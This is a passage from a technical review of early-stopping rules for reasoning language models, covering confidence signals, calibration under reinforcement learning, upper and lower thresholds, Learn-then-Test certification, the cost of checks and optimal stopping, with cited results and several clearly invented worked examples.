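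Wrong answers from real models also differ in whether more reasoning could correct them. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, restarted Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters from many points along their wrong traces on hard mathematics problems, usually with 8 or 16 continuations per point. They counted a point as unrecoverable if no more than about one continuation in ten succeeded from that point or any later one. More than half of the wrong traces were unrecoverable before the model had written anything. Others became unrecoverable at a particular step, and the rest, the near misses, stayed recoverable to the end.

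Subhnil and colleagues then trained a classifier on the models' hidden states to predict whether the final answer was right. It was well calibrated, with a ranking ability of 0.81. But for the 8-billion-parameter model, it gave a score of at least 0.5 to 81% of the traces ruined by one step, about the same share of the hopeless ones, and 47% of the near misses. Good calibration can hide these high scores because most of the traces were right, so the wrong ones had little weight in the average.

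By the end of the trace, the signal may therefore show high confidence on many questions the model can't answer correctly. A monitor would rightly save tokens by stopping on these questions, but it would return wrong answers with high scores.

The hidden states do contain information about which traces can still be rescued. A second classifier, trained on the success rates of the continuations, tended to score ruined traces below near misses, whereas the original had scored them above. The two classifiers' training also differed in other ways, so the labels may not fully explain the change.

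### How well confidence predicts a right answer

Reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than ordinary models do. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same 32-billion-parameter models on six sets of 1,000 questions. Each model solved the question, reasoned about its confidence, and picked one of ten confidence levels. The reasoning model did better on all three of calibration error, Brier score and ranking ability in 33 of 36 comparisons.

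*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and accuracy for five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and 0.48 for the other models. But models were overconfident on some tasks, such as logic puzzles from a law school admission test.

A reasoning model's stated confidence can be more accurate than an ordinary model's and still be unreliable. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, thinking cut Qwen3-32B's calibration error on one set of factual questions from 0.40 to 0.23, but its average confidence was still far from its actual accuracy. Ranking ability also depended heavily on the subject. The reasoning models reached 0.78 to 0.87 on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, but only 0.54 to 0.59 on the non-mathematical questions in SuperGPQA, another hard multiple-choice benchmark. A monitor that relied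 on stated confidence for those SuperGPQA questions would do little better than chance, even though the same models had lower Brier scores than their ordinary versions.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and a Gemini thinking model and found that their stated confidence was typically above 85%, even when they were wrong. For most of them, calibration error rose almost in a straight line as accuracy fell, though Claude's error depended on accuracy least. A model that always states about 90% confidence would produce that straight line, because it would look well calibrated on a benchmark where it gets 90% right and be off by 50 points on one where it gets 40% right.

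Hidden states add only modest predictive power. Subhnil and colleagues also trained a classifier on eleven features of the text alone, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, and its ranking ability was 0.77 to 0.78, compared with 0.81 with hidden states. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that early in the reasoning, hidden states added little across questions once the baseline included question difficulty. They still separated right from wrong answers to the same question, which is more useful for choosing among several attempts than for deciding which questions should get more tokens.

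*What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports that a hidden-state classifier's Brier score improves from 0.157 for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 0.121 for a 14-billion-parameter one. These scores are hard to interpret without the models' accuracy. If a model was right 80% of the time, a signal that gave every answer a 0.8 probability of being correct would get a Brier score of 0.16.

### Whether reinforcement learning makes calibration worse

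Reinforcement learning usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, however sure the model was. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) argues that this doesn't penalise guessing and so tends to damage calibration. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove the stronger claim that, unless training also rewards variety, the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single correct response. The model then gives a probability close to 1 to whatever it writes, including its mistakes on unfamiliar questions.

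When Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics problems with its thinking mode off, its mean confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from 0.88 to above 0.98. The table averages results over five sets of mathematics problems.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Overconfidence error | Ranking ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| After training | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |

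Calibration error fell because accuracy rose towards confidence, which was far too high. Ma and colleagues therefore also report an overconfidence error, which counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy, and this error rose. Their published formula can't produce these figures, since an error summed over some of the groups can't exceed the same error summed over all of them. The weighting they used must differ from the one in the formula.

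After training, the ranking ability of the confidence that the model stated in words fell from 0.61 to 0.53. This fall matters more for a reasoning budget. Confidence also varied less from answer to answer, which makes it harder to separate answers with a threshold.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than training on example answers did, but the model stayed overconfident. Training on example answers gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar data.

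This is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary ones. They compared stated confidence with and without a long trace, while Ma and colleagues compared one model before and after training without such traces. Long reasoning may improve the calibration of stated confidence even as the training that produces such reasoning pushes token probabilities towards 1.

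### Whether more reasoning makes a model more confident when it is wrong

Mei and colleagues ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and cut calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy barely improved and calibration error grew.

Among the questions that a model got wrong at every effort level, the calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. No answer in this group is right, so the calibration error equals the average stated confidence. This means that o3-mini's average stated confidence rose by 7 points on questions it kept getting wrong.

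Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to judge how confident experts are in claims about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets consistently made calibration worse. Reasoning models reached 48.7% accuracy, against 89.3% for a system that searched for evidence, so the models lacked information.

Yoon and colleagues found the reverse. When they interrupted reasoning models' traces at successive points, calibration improved steadily towards the end, even on trivia, where reasoning does little for accuracy. They used open models and varied the point of interruption, while Mei and colleagues used commercial models and varied the effort setting. Both studies date from 2025, and neither settles the question for current models. But if a model's confidence gradually rises on questions it can't solve, a monitor with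 a fixed threshold will eventually accept a wrong answer.

### Training a model to be calibrated

The Brier score can serve as part of the reward because a model minimises its expected score by reporting its confidence honestly. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an expected Brier score of 0.24, while stating 0.9 gives 0.33. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. *Beyond Binary Rewards* uses one in RLCR, a method that rewards the model for both its answer and its stated numerical confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea to the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as at the end.

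In Ma and colleagues' comparison, RLCR cut the error of stated confidence from 0.372 to 0.139, but accuracy fell slightly, from 57.4% to 56.5%, and on AIME 2024 it fell from 40.0% to 32.8%. They blame a conflict between improving accuracy and correcting confidence. In an overconfident model, changes that raise accuracy tend to raise confidence too, and changes that lower confidence tend to lower accuracy.

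Their own method, DCPO, therefore rewards the two parts of the response separately. The reasoning and answer earn the usual reward for being right. The confidence, which the model writes afterwards, earns

−|stated confidence − (λ × share of attempts that were right + (1 − λ) × [this attempt was right])|

where the model makes eight attempts at each problem and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. With λ at one half and five of eight attempts right, the target is 0.81 for a right attempt and 0.31 for a wrong one. Averaged over the five sets, accuracy was 60.8%, as good as with ordinary reinforcement learning, and calibration error was 0.128.

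*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) connects calibration to a reasoning budget. Its models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, choose among listed options and give each a probability, in tasks such as routing requests. The AutoThink versions first read the probabilities without reasoning. If the top option has a probability of at least 0.9, they return it. Otherwise they reason for up to 4,096 tokens, read the probabilities again, and combine the two readings with weights of 25% and 75%.

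Training rewards each trace for how much it improves the probabilities under a proper scoring rule, minus a penalty for length. This reward comes close to measuring the value of continuing, but the decision to reason still depends only on current confidence.

On 7,800 generated problems that need careful computation, the 27-billion-parameter model answered 39% directly, with 96% accuracy. On the rest, reasoning raised accuracy from 57% to 93%, correcting 1,783 answers and making 94 correct answers wrong. Smaller models gave more wrong answers with high confidence. On other test questions, an operator who wanted at most 5% errors could accept only 2% of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers.

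The reinforcement learning improved calibration only slightly. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it lowered the calibration error after reasoning from 9.0 to 8.1 points. Temperature scaling lowered the error to about 3 points with or without the reinforcement learning.

Zhuang and colleagues also found that calibration can fail when a system selects answers by score. Among answers that their 9-billion-parameter model scored between 0.8 and 0.9, 92% were right. When the model scored 32 candidates and returned the highest-scoring one, only 78% of the returned answers in that range were right, because picking the highest score favours scores that are high by luck. A monitor that stops at the first reading above a threshold also selects high scores, so an operator should test it on the answers it would return.

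### Where signals break down

**Ambiguous questions.** Some uncertainty comes from ambiguous or missing information in the question. If the problem about Allen's age left out the sum of 162, no amount of reasoning would give an answer. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models write two to four times as many tokens on questions like this as on well-defined questions that they overthink. They often notice the gap early but keep going. A rule to think more when unsure would add to these wasted tokens, so the model should ask the user instead. Sampling several answers can help identify these cases. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) used ten answers per question to sort uncertainty into ambiguity, missing knowledge or both. Clarifying the question then reduced uncertainty most where the method had attributed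 it to ambiguity.

Averaged probabilities are a weak signal for long answers, and this weakness can be severe on programs. In *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026) ran DEER on two sets of programming tasks.

| Model | LiveCodeBench, full reasoning | With DEER | HumanEval, full reasoning | With DEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 44.2% | 17.4% | 89.7% | 47.1% |
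| Qwen3-4B | 46.8% | 25.8% | 93.3% | 50.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.5% | 51.1% | 95.9% | 90.6% |

DEER cut about 85% of Nemotron's tokens on both sets, so it was stopping almost at once. Yang and colleagues had reported a gain on short programs, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the model and the threshold. Confidence stated after the answer can work better. With DCPO training, it scored 0.80 to 0.91 for ranking ability on three sets of programming tasks. Essays are harder still because they have no right answer, so an operator needs a grader's judgement before making either measurement.

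A model can make consistent errors, giving the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 extra answers to each trivia or science question and looked for errors that all of them shared. As models grew, other errors became much rarer, but consistent errors did not. A signal based on agreement had a ranking ability of 0.82 to 0.92 on ordinary errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent ones. Scores can fall below 0.5, which is worse than chance, because consistent errors have perfect agreement and some right answers don't.

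Hidden-state classifiers also did worse on consistent errors, scoring 0.75 to 0.86. Having another model read the answer helped, because models rarely share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. This method would still miss errors that both models share.

Classifiers lose much of their ranking ability on tasks they weren't trained for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained classifiers on each of 25 reasoning tasks and tested them on the others. They beat chance in 587 of 600 pairs of tasks, but between different types of reasoning their mean ranking ability was only 0.65 for one model and 0.62 for the other. For Llama 3.1 8B, classifiers trained on arithmetic scored 0.55 to 0.60 outside arithmetic. Remapped scores are also less reliable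 on new datasets, where Zhuang and colleagues found overconfidence of up to 6.1 points.

### When a crude signal is good enough

Still, a signal only has to rank questions usefully. Li and colleagues' prediction of agreement is a rough guide to difficulty, but it saved tokens at equal accuracy. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests on ordinary questions, the 9-billion-parameter model gained 1.0 point of accuracy by reasoning only when its confidence was below 0.9. Reasoning on every question gave no further gain in accuracy and used 868 tokens per question instead of 596.

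Hosseini and colleagues tested the order directly. They took 480 Nemotron traces on AIME 2024, asked for a provisional answer before each "Wait", and sorted these answers into groups by confidence. For each answer they computed

gain = [final answer is right] − [provisional answer is right]

The average gain was largest at low confidence and close to zero at high confidence. The confidence score is not presented as a calibrated probability, and it doesn't need to be one for this purpose. But the traces come from only 30 problems, all in competition mathematics, where many questions with uncertain answers are solvable.

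Whether such a signal helps depends on the mix of questions. In the four-case example, suppose only 5 of the 40 unsure questions are solvable and 35 are hopeless. The signal's ranking ability rises from 0.82 to 0.88, because more of the low-scoring answers are now wrong. But continuing on the unsure questions now gains two answers for 120,000 tokens, the same as the average gain from continuing on 40 questions picked at random. An operator who measured only ranking ability would think the signal had improved. The operator could find the problem by computing the average gain in each confidence group on their own questions, which requires only recorded traces and the right answers.

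## Turn the signal into a stopping rule

Even with a signal that ranks questions well, the monitor needs a condition on the score for ending a trace. Most of the methods described so far use a single upper threshold u and stop at the first reading where the score reaches it.

### A threshold needs an error rate

A threshold of 0.95 doesn't guarantee that 95% of the answers will be right. The scale depends on how the software computes the score. DEER averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so its scores lie between 0 and 1. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) averages the logarithms of those probabilities, so an answer that scores 0.97 in DEER gets about −0.03. EAT's score is a variance, and the monitor stops the reasoning when the variance is low.

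The same threshold can also behave differently from task to task. In *LYNX*, Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025) call a fixed cut-off such as 0.9 brittle across datasets and sampling temperatures. When Nguyen and colleagues moved early-stopping methods from short answers to programs, they multiplied the thresholds by 0.99 to avoid being too strict.

To see what a threshold does, the operator can apply it to recorded traces with known answers and count the outcomes. The invented results below are for one signal on 250 questions, with lost questions counted relative to full reasoning.

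| Threshold | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions lost | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Share lost | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| Mean tokens per question | 2,600 | 2,200 | 1,900 | 1,750 | 1,400 |

A different signal would need different thresholds to produce the same losses, and Wang and colleagues found large differences between signals. They name two cases where this step is unnecessary. A researcher who only wants to compare signals can try every threshold and plot the results. Also, if a score of 0.9 really meant a 90% chance of being right, choosing a threshold would set the error rate directly.

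An operator who accepts 5% lost questions might pick a threshold of 0.90, since 12 out of 250 is 4.8%. But the next 250 questions could easily produce 16 losses, and the more thresholds the operator tries, the more likely one is to look good by luck.

### A second threshold for hopeless traces

An upper threshold also does nothing about a trace that never becomes confident. In the earlier example with four kinds of question, the 20 unsure and hopeless ones each used 3,000 extra tokens for nothing. *Conformal Thinking*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adds a lower threshold that gives up on such traces. It rises with the tokens spent:

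lower threshold = l + (u − l) / (1 + e^(−c × (tokens so far − s × B)))

B is the most tokens a question may use, l is the floor, and u is the ceiling, usually the upper threshold. The constant c sets how steeply the threshold rises, and s sets where in the budget the rise happens. Because the lower threshold rises, it ends traces whose confidence has stopped improving as well as traces whose confidence falls.

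Suppose B is 10,000 tokens, u is 0.95, l is 0, c is 0.001 and s is 0.5. The two traces are invented.

| Tokens so far | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Confidence, first trace | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.97: stops and answers |
| Confidence, second trace | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40: gives up | – |

Giving up on the second trace saves 4,000 tokens if it would otherwise have run to the limit. But the rule would also give up on a slow trace with a confidence of 0.60 at 6,000 tokens, even if that trace would have found the right answer at 9,000.

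Wang and colleagues define a loss for each kind of mistake. For the upper threshold, the loss is 1 if the model stops because it is confident but its answer is wrong, and 0 otherwise. For the lower threshold, the loss is the share of readings, from the stopping point to the end of the budget, at which the answer would have been right. If the lower threshold stops the model at the sixth of ten readings, and the answers at readings six to ten would have been wrong, wrong, right, right and right, the loss is 3/5.

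The upper loss counts every confident wrong answer, including answers to questions that full reasoning also gets wrong. It is therefore stricter than counting only the questions that full reasoning gets right and early stopping gets wrong. On a hard benchmark, a rule may be unable to meet a low target even if it doesn't reduce accuracy.

Two more quantities measure waste. For the upper threshold, waste is the number of readings between the first right answer and the stop, divided by the number of readings the budget allows. In the example of Allen's age, the rule that waits for three matching answers stops at the seventh reading, but the answer was already right at the fifth, so its waste is 2/7. For the lower threshold, waste is the number of wrong readings before the stop, divided by the same total.

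The operator then chooses a signal and a threshold as follows:

1. Measure the average loss of every combination of signal and threshold on n questions with known answers.
2. Add a finite-sample correction, √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)), where δ is the accepted chance that the true loss is higher than the corrected figure.
3. Discard every combination whose corrected loss is above the target.
4. Of those that remain, take the one with the least waste.

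The correction is large for small samples. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), it is 7.7 points for 250 questions and 17.3 points for 50. Wang and colleagues set the upper threshold first, then hold it fixed while choosing the lower one.

Tests of the procedure used Qwen3-8B on 1,011 AIME problems. Each of 40 random splits set aside 50 problems for choosing the thresholds and measured the error on the rest. Without the correction, the error often exceeded the target, especially for the lower threshold, which has more constants that can fit noise. With the correction, the error stayed below the target. This is good evidence that the method is safe, but much of the safety comes from the size of the margin. At 95% confidence, no target below 17% could be met with 50 problems, and a 5% target would require about 600 even if the rule made no mistakes.

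The correction also covers only a single combination chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues note that searching over many combinations requires a larger correction, but they kept the simple version and relied on the measured error.

No signal was the most efficient at every target, so letting the procedure choose among signals saved tokens. On Qwen3-8B, the procedure consistently chose a classifier on hidden states. That classifier was trained on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, nearly the same years as the test problems, which may have inflated its results.

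### Mixing solvable and unsolvable questions

The benefit of the lower threshold depends on how many questions the model can't solve. To measure this, Wang and colleagues pooled AIME and GPQA questions and called a question solvable if Qwen3-8B got it right with the full budget. They then built sets with solvable-to-unsolvable ratios of 3:1, 1:1 and 1:3.

In the 3:1 set, the upper threshold alone produced most of the savings, and the lower one added little. In the 1:1 and 1:3 sets, the upper threshold alone saved few tokens, because many traces never reached that level of confidence and ran to the limit. Adding the lower threshold cut token use with similar accuracy, even though the researchers counted every abandoned question as wrong. With both thresholds, solvable questions mostly ended at the upper one and unsolvable questions mostly at the lower.

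The tokens saved by lowering the threshold depend on the mix of solvable and unsolvable questions. As a hypothetical example, suppose the model becomes confident after 3,000 tokens on a solvable question and runs to 10,000 on an unsolvable one. If the lower threshold stops it at 6,000 on unsolvable questions and doesn't affect solvable ones, it saves 4,000 tokens on each unsolvable question and none on the others.

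| Solvable to unsolvable | Upper threshold only | Both thresholds | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 | 4,750 tokens | 3,750 tokens | 21% |
| 1:1 | 6,500 tokens | 4,500 tokens | 31% |
| 1:3 | 8,250 tokens | 5,250 tokens | 36% |

The test sets may make the job look easier than it is. Qwen3-8B solves far fewer GPQA questions than AIME problems, so the unsolvable group probably contains more science questions. The lower threshold could then be partly detecting a question's subject rather than whether the model can solve it.

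The lower threshold can also break the upper threshold's guarantee on the error rate. Suppose that without the lower threshold, the model would answer 100 questions and get 10 wrong, an error rate of 10%. If the lower threshold makes it give up on 20% of the questions it would get wrong and 50% of those it would get right, 8 wrong and 45 right answers remain, and the error rate rises to 15%. Wang and colleagues expect this only when the questions change so much that the lower threshold fails completely. When they chose the thresholds on questions with short traces and tested on long ones, the lower threshold did perform poorly, since its shape depends on trace length, while the upper threshold performed better.

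### Certify a threshold with Learn-then-Test

The correction above is cautious because it assumes very little about the losses. When the loss on each question is either 0 or 1, a binomial test gives a much tighter bound from the same data. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of such tests. Its method works for any trained model and any kind of data, and unlike the method in *Conformal Thinking*, it doesn't assume that the error only rises or only falls as the threshold changes.

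Dong and colleagues apply it to stopping rules. The quantity they limit is the share of all questions that the rule loses. With a target of 5% and 95% confidence, it works like this:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration questions, and order them from cautious to aggressive.
2. Count how many of the n calibration questions the first candidate loses, and call the number k.
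3. Assume that the candidate is unsafe, so that it loses more than 5% of questions in the long run. Compute the p-value, which is the chance of seeing k losses or fewer if the true rate were exactly 5%: p = Pr[Bin(n, 0.05) ≤ k].
4. If p is at most 0.05, certify the candidate and test the next one. If not, stop testing.
5. Use the certified candidate with the lowest cost.

A rule that loses exactly 5% of questions would lose 12.5 out of 250 on average. These are the results for the invented thresholds above:

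| Threshold | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions lost out of 250 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| p-value | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.065 | 0.52 |
| Result | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Not tested |

A threshold passes with up to six losses and fails with seven, so the operator uses 0.95, at 1,900 tokens per question. The 0.90 threshold fails with a p-value of 0.52, meaning that a rule with a true loss rate of 5% would do at least this well about half the time.

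Testing the thresholds in a fixed order limits the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance of at least one false pass among N independent tests as 1 − (1 − δ)^N, which is 64% for 20 tests at the 5% level. The usual remedy is to divide δ by the number of tests, but with 101 thresholds, each could then lose only 2 of the 250 questions and still pass. A fixed order lets us keep δ at 5% for every test, because an unsafe threshold can pass only if the first unsafe one in the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

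An operator who wants to test a second family of rules, such as fixed budgets from long to short, has to split the error level between the two families, 0.025 each. A rule with six losses then fails (p = 0.031), and a rule with five passes (p = 0.013). In the example, the threshold of 0.95 no longer passes, so the operator has to use 0.97, which takes 300 more tokens per question, unless a certified fixed budget uses fewer tokens. With four families, a rule can have at most four losses.

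Small samples can make certification impossible. Even a rule that loses no calibration questions passes only if there are at least 59 of them, or 72 when two families share the error level. The choice of test matters even more. When Dong and colleagues replaced the binomial test with the looser kind of correction described earlier, their learned rule's average saving fell from 22.7% to 0.9%.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and future questions are drawn independently from the same distribution, with the same model and sampling settings. A service calibrated on school arithmetic loses the guarantee if it starts to receive university physics. When Dong and colleagues moved certified learned rules from one benchmark to another, losses exceeded 5% in 18 of 44 cases. Ordinary logs would not show these losses, because identifying them requires the answer the model would have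 given if it had kept reasoning. The operator has to let the model finish its reasoning on a sample of questions with known answers and count the losses again.

Even under that assumption, the guarantee covers only the average. With 95% confidence, at most 5% of questions will be lost, but a reader can't tell from an answer whether it is one of them.

It also matters which error a guarantee limits. Akgül and colleagues set their threshold using only the readings where the forced answer was right, so that a chosen share of them, say 90%, would pass. They describe this as a limit on wrong early exits, but it limits how many right answers the rule rejects. Suppose there are 100 right and 100 wrong readings. If 90 of the right ones and 60 of the wrong ones pass, then 60 of the 150 exits are wrong, or 40%. The savings they report, such as 40–65% of the tokens on grade-school problems at equal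 or better accuracy, don't depend on this guarantee.

### Train the rule on what stopping loses

Learn-then-Test can certify a poor rule as easily as a good one, because a poor rule simply gets a cautious threshold. To save more tokens, the operator needs a better score, and a classifier that combines several signals can provide one. The one that Dong and colleagues built uses eight features:

- the length of the trace so far and the number of the reading
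- the mean log-probability and the mean entropy of the provisional answer
- whether the answer repeats the previous one, how long it has stayed the same, and how often it has come up so far
- the density of words such as "wait" in the reasoning

Dong and colleagues train the signal to predict whether stopping early would give a wrong answer where full reasoning would give a right one, which is also the quantity they certify. This safe-to-stop label differs from a label for correct answers only when the provisional answer and the answer after full reasoning are both wrong.

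| Provisional answer | Answer after full reasoning | Label "answer is right" | Label "safe to stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Stop | Stop |
| Right | Wrong | Stop | Stop |
| Wrong | Right | Continue | Continue |
| Wrong | Wrong | Continue | Stop |

Limiting the share of lost questions limits the damage to accuracy, because

accuracy of full reasoning − accuracy of the rule = share lost − share gained

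where the gained questions are those that the rule stops on a right answer that full reasoning would have abandoned. The drop in accuracy can therefore never exceed the share lost.

Dong and colleagues trained the same classifier on both labels for 15 combinations of model and benchmark, always certified at 5%. The safe-to-stop label saved more tokens in 11, the right-answer label saved more in three, and one was a tie. The difference was largest on MMLU-Pro with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1, where the safe-to-stop label saved 23.9% and the right-answer label 7.6%. Full reasoning gets 40% of the questions wrong in that setting, so the case in the last row of the table is common. Competition mathematics with the same model was one of the three exceptions, where the right-answer label saved 22.3% and the safe-to-stop label 14.9%.

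Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) faced the same choice of label earlier, in *Thought calibration*. They also used Learn-then-Test, with classifiers that take hidden states as input. They noted that a rule that waits for a correct answer may never stop the model, so they trained the classifiers to predict whether the current answer matches the one the model gives at its maximum budget. Their rule cut thinking tokens by up to 60% on questions similar to those used for calibration and by up to 20% on other benchmarks. In the worst case, it was as efficient as a fixed budget.

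On a hopeless question, a safe-to-stop rule makes the model return a wrong answer quickly, whereas a lower threshold makes it give up. Giving up is more useful if the operator can pass abandoned questions to a stronger model or a person, but it has no advantage if every question must get an answer.

### Count the cost of checking

A rule that reads provisional answers has to pay for them, and sometimes for much more. Dong and colleagues write the cost of a rule that checks after B₁, B₂, … tokens and stops at the j-th check as

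cost = Bⱼ + Σ(k ≤ j) ℓₖ + r × [ Σ(k ≤ j) (P + Bₖ) + Σ(k < j) (P + Bₖ) ]

ℓₖ is the length of the k-th provisional answer, P is the length of the question, and r is the price of a re-sent token compared with a written one. The sums in the brackets count the text that the software re-sends for each check and, except after the last one, to resume the reasoning.

If the server can branch from text it has already processed, r is zero. If input costs a quarter as much as output and the provider discounts cached input by 90%, r is 0.025. Without the discount, r is 0.25. The table applies the formula to the trace about Allen's age, with an assumed 50-token question and about five tokens per provisional answer.

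| Rule | r = 0 | r = 0.025 | r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six checks, stops at 768 tokens | 796 | 893 | 1,766 |
| Two checks, at 384 and 768, stops at 768 | 778 | 820 | 1,200 |
| Fixed budget of 512 tokens, one answer | 517 | 531 | 658 |
| Full reasoning | 1,065 | 1,065 | 1,065 |

When input is billed at full price, both rules that check repeatedly cost more than letting the model finish. Checking less often helps but gives the rule fewer chances to stop. The operator can therefore enter sparse and dense schedules as separate families and use certification to choose between them, though each family then gets a smaller error level.

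Re-sent text matters mostly to customers who pay by the token. When Dong and colleagues switched the cache off completely on their own server, a rule with 14 possible checks took at most 4% more time per written token, because a model reads text much faster than it writes it.

The software also has to end each provisional answer promptly. When it stopped at the first line break, the answers averaged 4 to 11 tokens. Without that stop, some models went on to explain their answers, and the average reached 43. Small changes in how the software asks can also add computation. DTSR originally asked the model about its progress in a new message, which made the stored text unusable, so Nguyen and colleagues tested a variant that adds the question directly after the reasoning.

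Checks also use more tokens on programming tasks, because the first 20 tokens of a program are usually imports and a function name, which give no indication of whether the program will work. Nguyen and colleagues therefore allowed 100 tokens per check instead of 20. They excluded methods that need complete provisional programs from the main comparison because those methods require so much computation.

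Published savings may omit some of this. Akgül and colleagues criticise an earlier method for counting only its visible output, although it also sampled extra text while reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues count all the tokens a method writes, including the checks, but assume a perfect cache, so their totals correspond to r = 0.

### Weigh the next stretch of reasoning

Most of the rules above compare a score with a limit chosen in advance, without estimating the value of continuing. Optimal stopping, a branch of decision theory, weighs the likely gain from more reasoning against the extra tokens it would use, and it allows the model to stop at any point.

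Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, give each possible stopping point a reward equal to accuracy minus λ times the tokens used, where λ is the price of a token as before. Counting only the tokens still to come, the best achievable value V at any point satisfies

V(now) = max { A(now), average of [ V(after the next step) − λ × tokens in that step ] }

A is the chance that the present answer is right. The second term averages over the ways the model might continue, including the option to stop later. This matters when a step brings no gain by itself. Suppose that λ is 0.0001, so the formula subtracts 10 points of accuracy for every 1,000 tokens. The next 500 tokens only set up a calculation, and the 500 after that finish it, raising the chance of a right answer from 30% to 90%. A rule that counts only the next 500 tokens would stop the model, because they bring a 5-point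 deduction and no gain. Under the formula, continuing is worth 0.80 and stopping is worth 0.30, so the model continues.

A fixed threshold on A can fail badly here, even if the monitor knows A exactly. Take that trace and another one with the same present chance of being right:

| | Right if stopped now | Further tokens | Right at the end | Value of stopping | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
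| Promising trace | 30% | 1,000 | 90% | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Hopeless trace | 30% | 5,000 | 30% | 0.30 | −0.20 |

A threshold treats the two traces alike, so it either stops both or continues both, and each choice gives an average of 0.30. The best rule continues only the promising one and gets 0.55. Ehab and colleagues prove that the best rule can outperform the best threshold by an arbitrarily large factor. The proof assumes that the rule can tell the two traces apart, which a real monitor can do only to some extent.

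*State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) derives much the same rule, in which the model continues when another step is worth more than stopping. It concludes that a fixed depth can't be optimal when continuing is worth more than stopping for some traces and less for others. *ESTAR* (2026) also starts from optimal stopping, but defines a safe stopping point as one where the answer the model gives if forced to stop already matches its final answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

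To train OS-Pruner, Ehab and colleagues recorded traces on about 40,000 mathematics problems and forced the model to answer after every paragraph. This took four days on four graphics processors for the slowest of their three models. A small add-on to the model then learned a probability of stopping at each paragraph. Since each paragraph already had a reward, they could compute the expected reward of any policy exactly, without generating new traces. When λ was low from the start, the add-on got stuck on always continuing, so they started with a higher λ and lowered it in stages.

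The baselines were classifiers with fixed thresholds and FlashThink, which has a separate model judge whether the reasoning is sufficient. The figures are averages over GSM8K, MATH-500 and two years of AIME, and count reasoning tokens only.

| Method | R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion parameters | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 71.4%, 4,823 tokens | 84.4%, 2,468 tokens |
| Classifier: answer is right | 70.8%, 4,272 tokens | 83.9%, 2,417 tokens |
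| Classifier: answer won't change | 70.2%, 4,185 tokens | 83.2%, 2,321 tokens |
| FlashThink | 69.8%, 3,719 tokens | 82.9%, 2,181 tokens |
| OS-Pruner | 71.1%, 3,671 tokens | 82.7%, 2,189 tokens |

On the older model, OS-Pruner beat the other stopping rules on both accuracy and tokens. It shortened reasoning most on easier problems, from 3,377 tokens to 1,325 on MATH-500 but only from 9,873 to 9,190 on AIME. On gpt-oss-20b, which reasons more briefly, OS-Pruner did no better than FlashThink.

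For each method, Ehab and colleagues show the setting that scored best on a combined measure of accuracy and length. An operator couldn't know that setting in advance. They also made the models give only a final answer after each stop. When they let the two 7-billion-parameter models answer freely, the models often kept reasoning in the answer, and the trade-off between accuracy and length became much harder to control.

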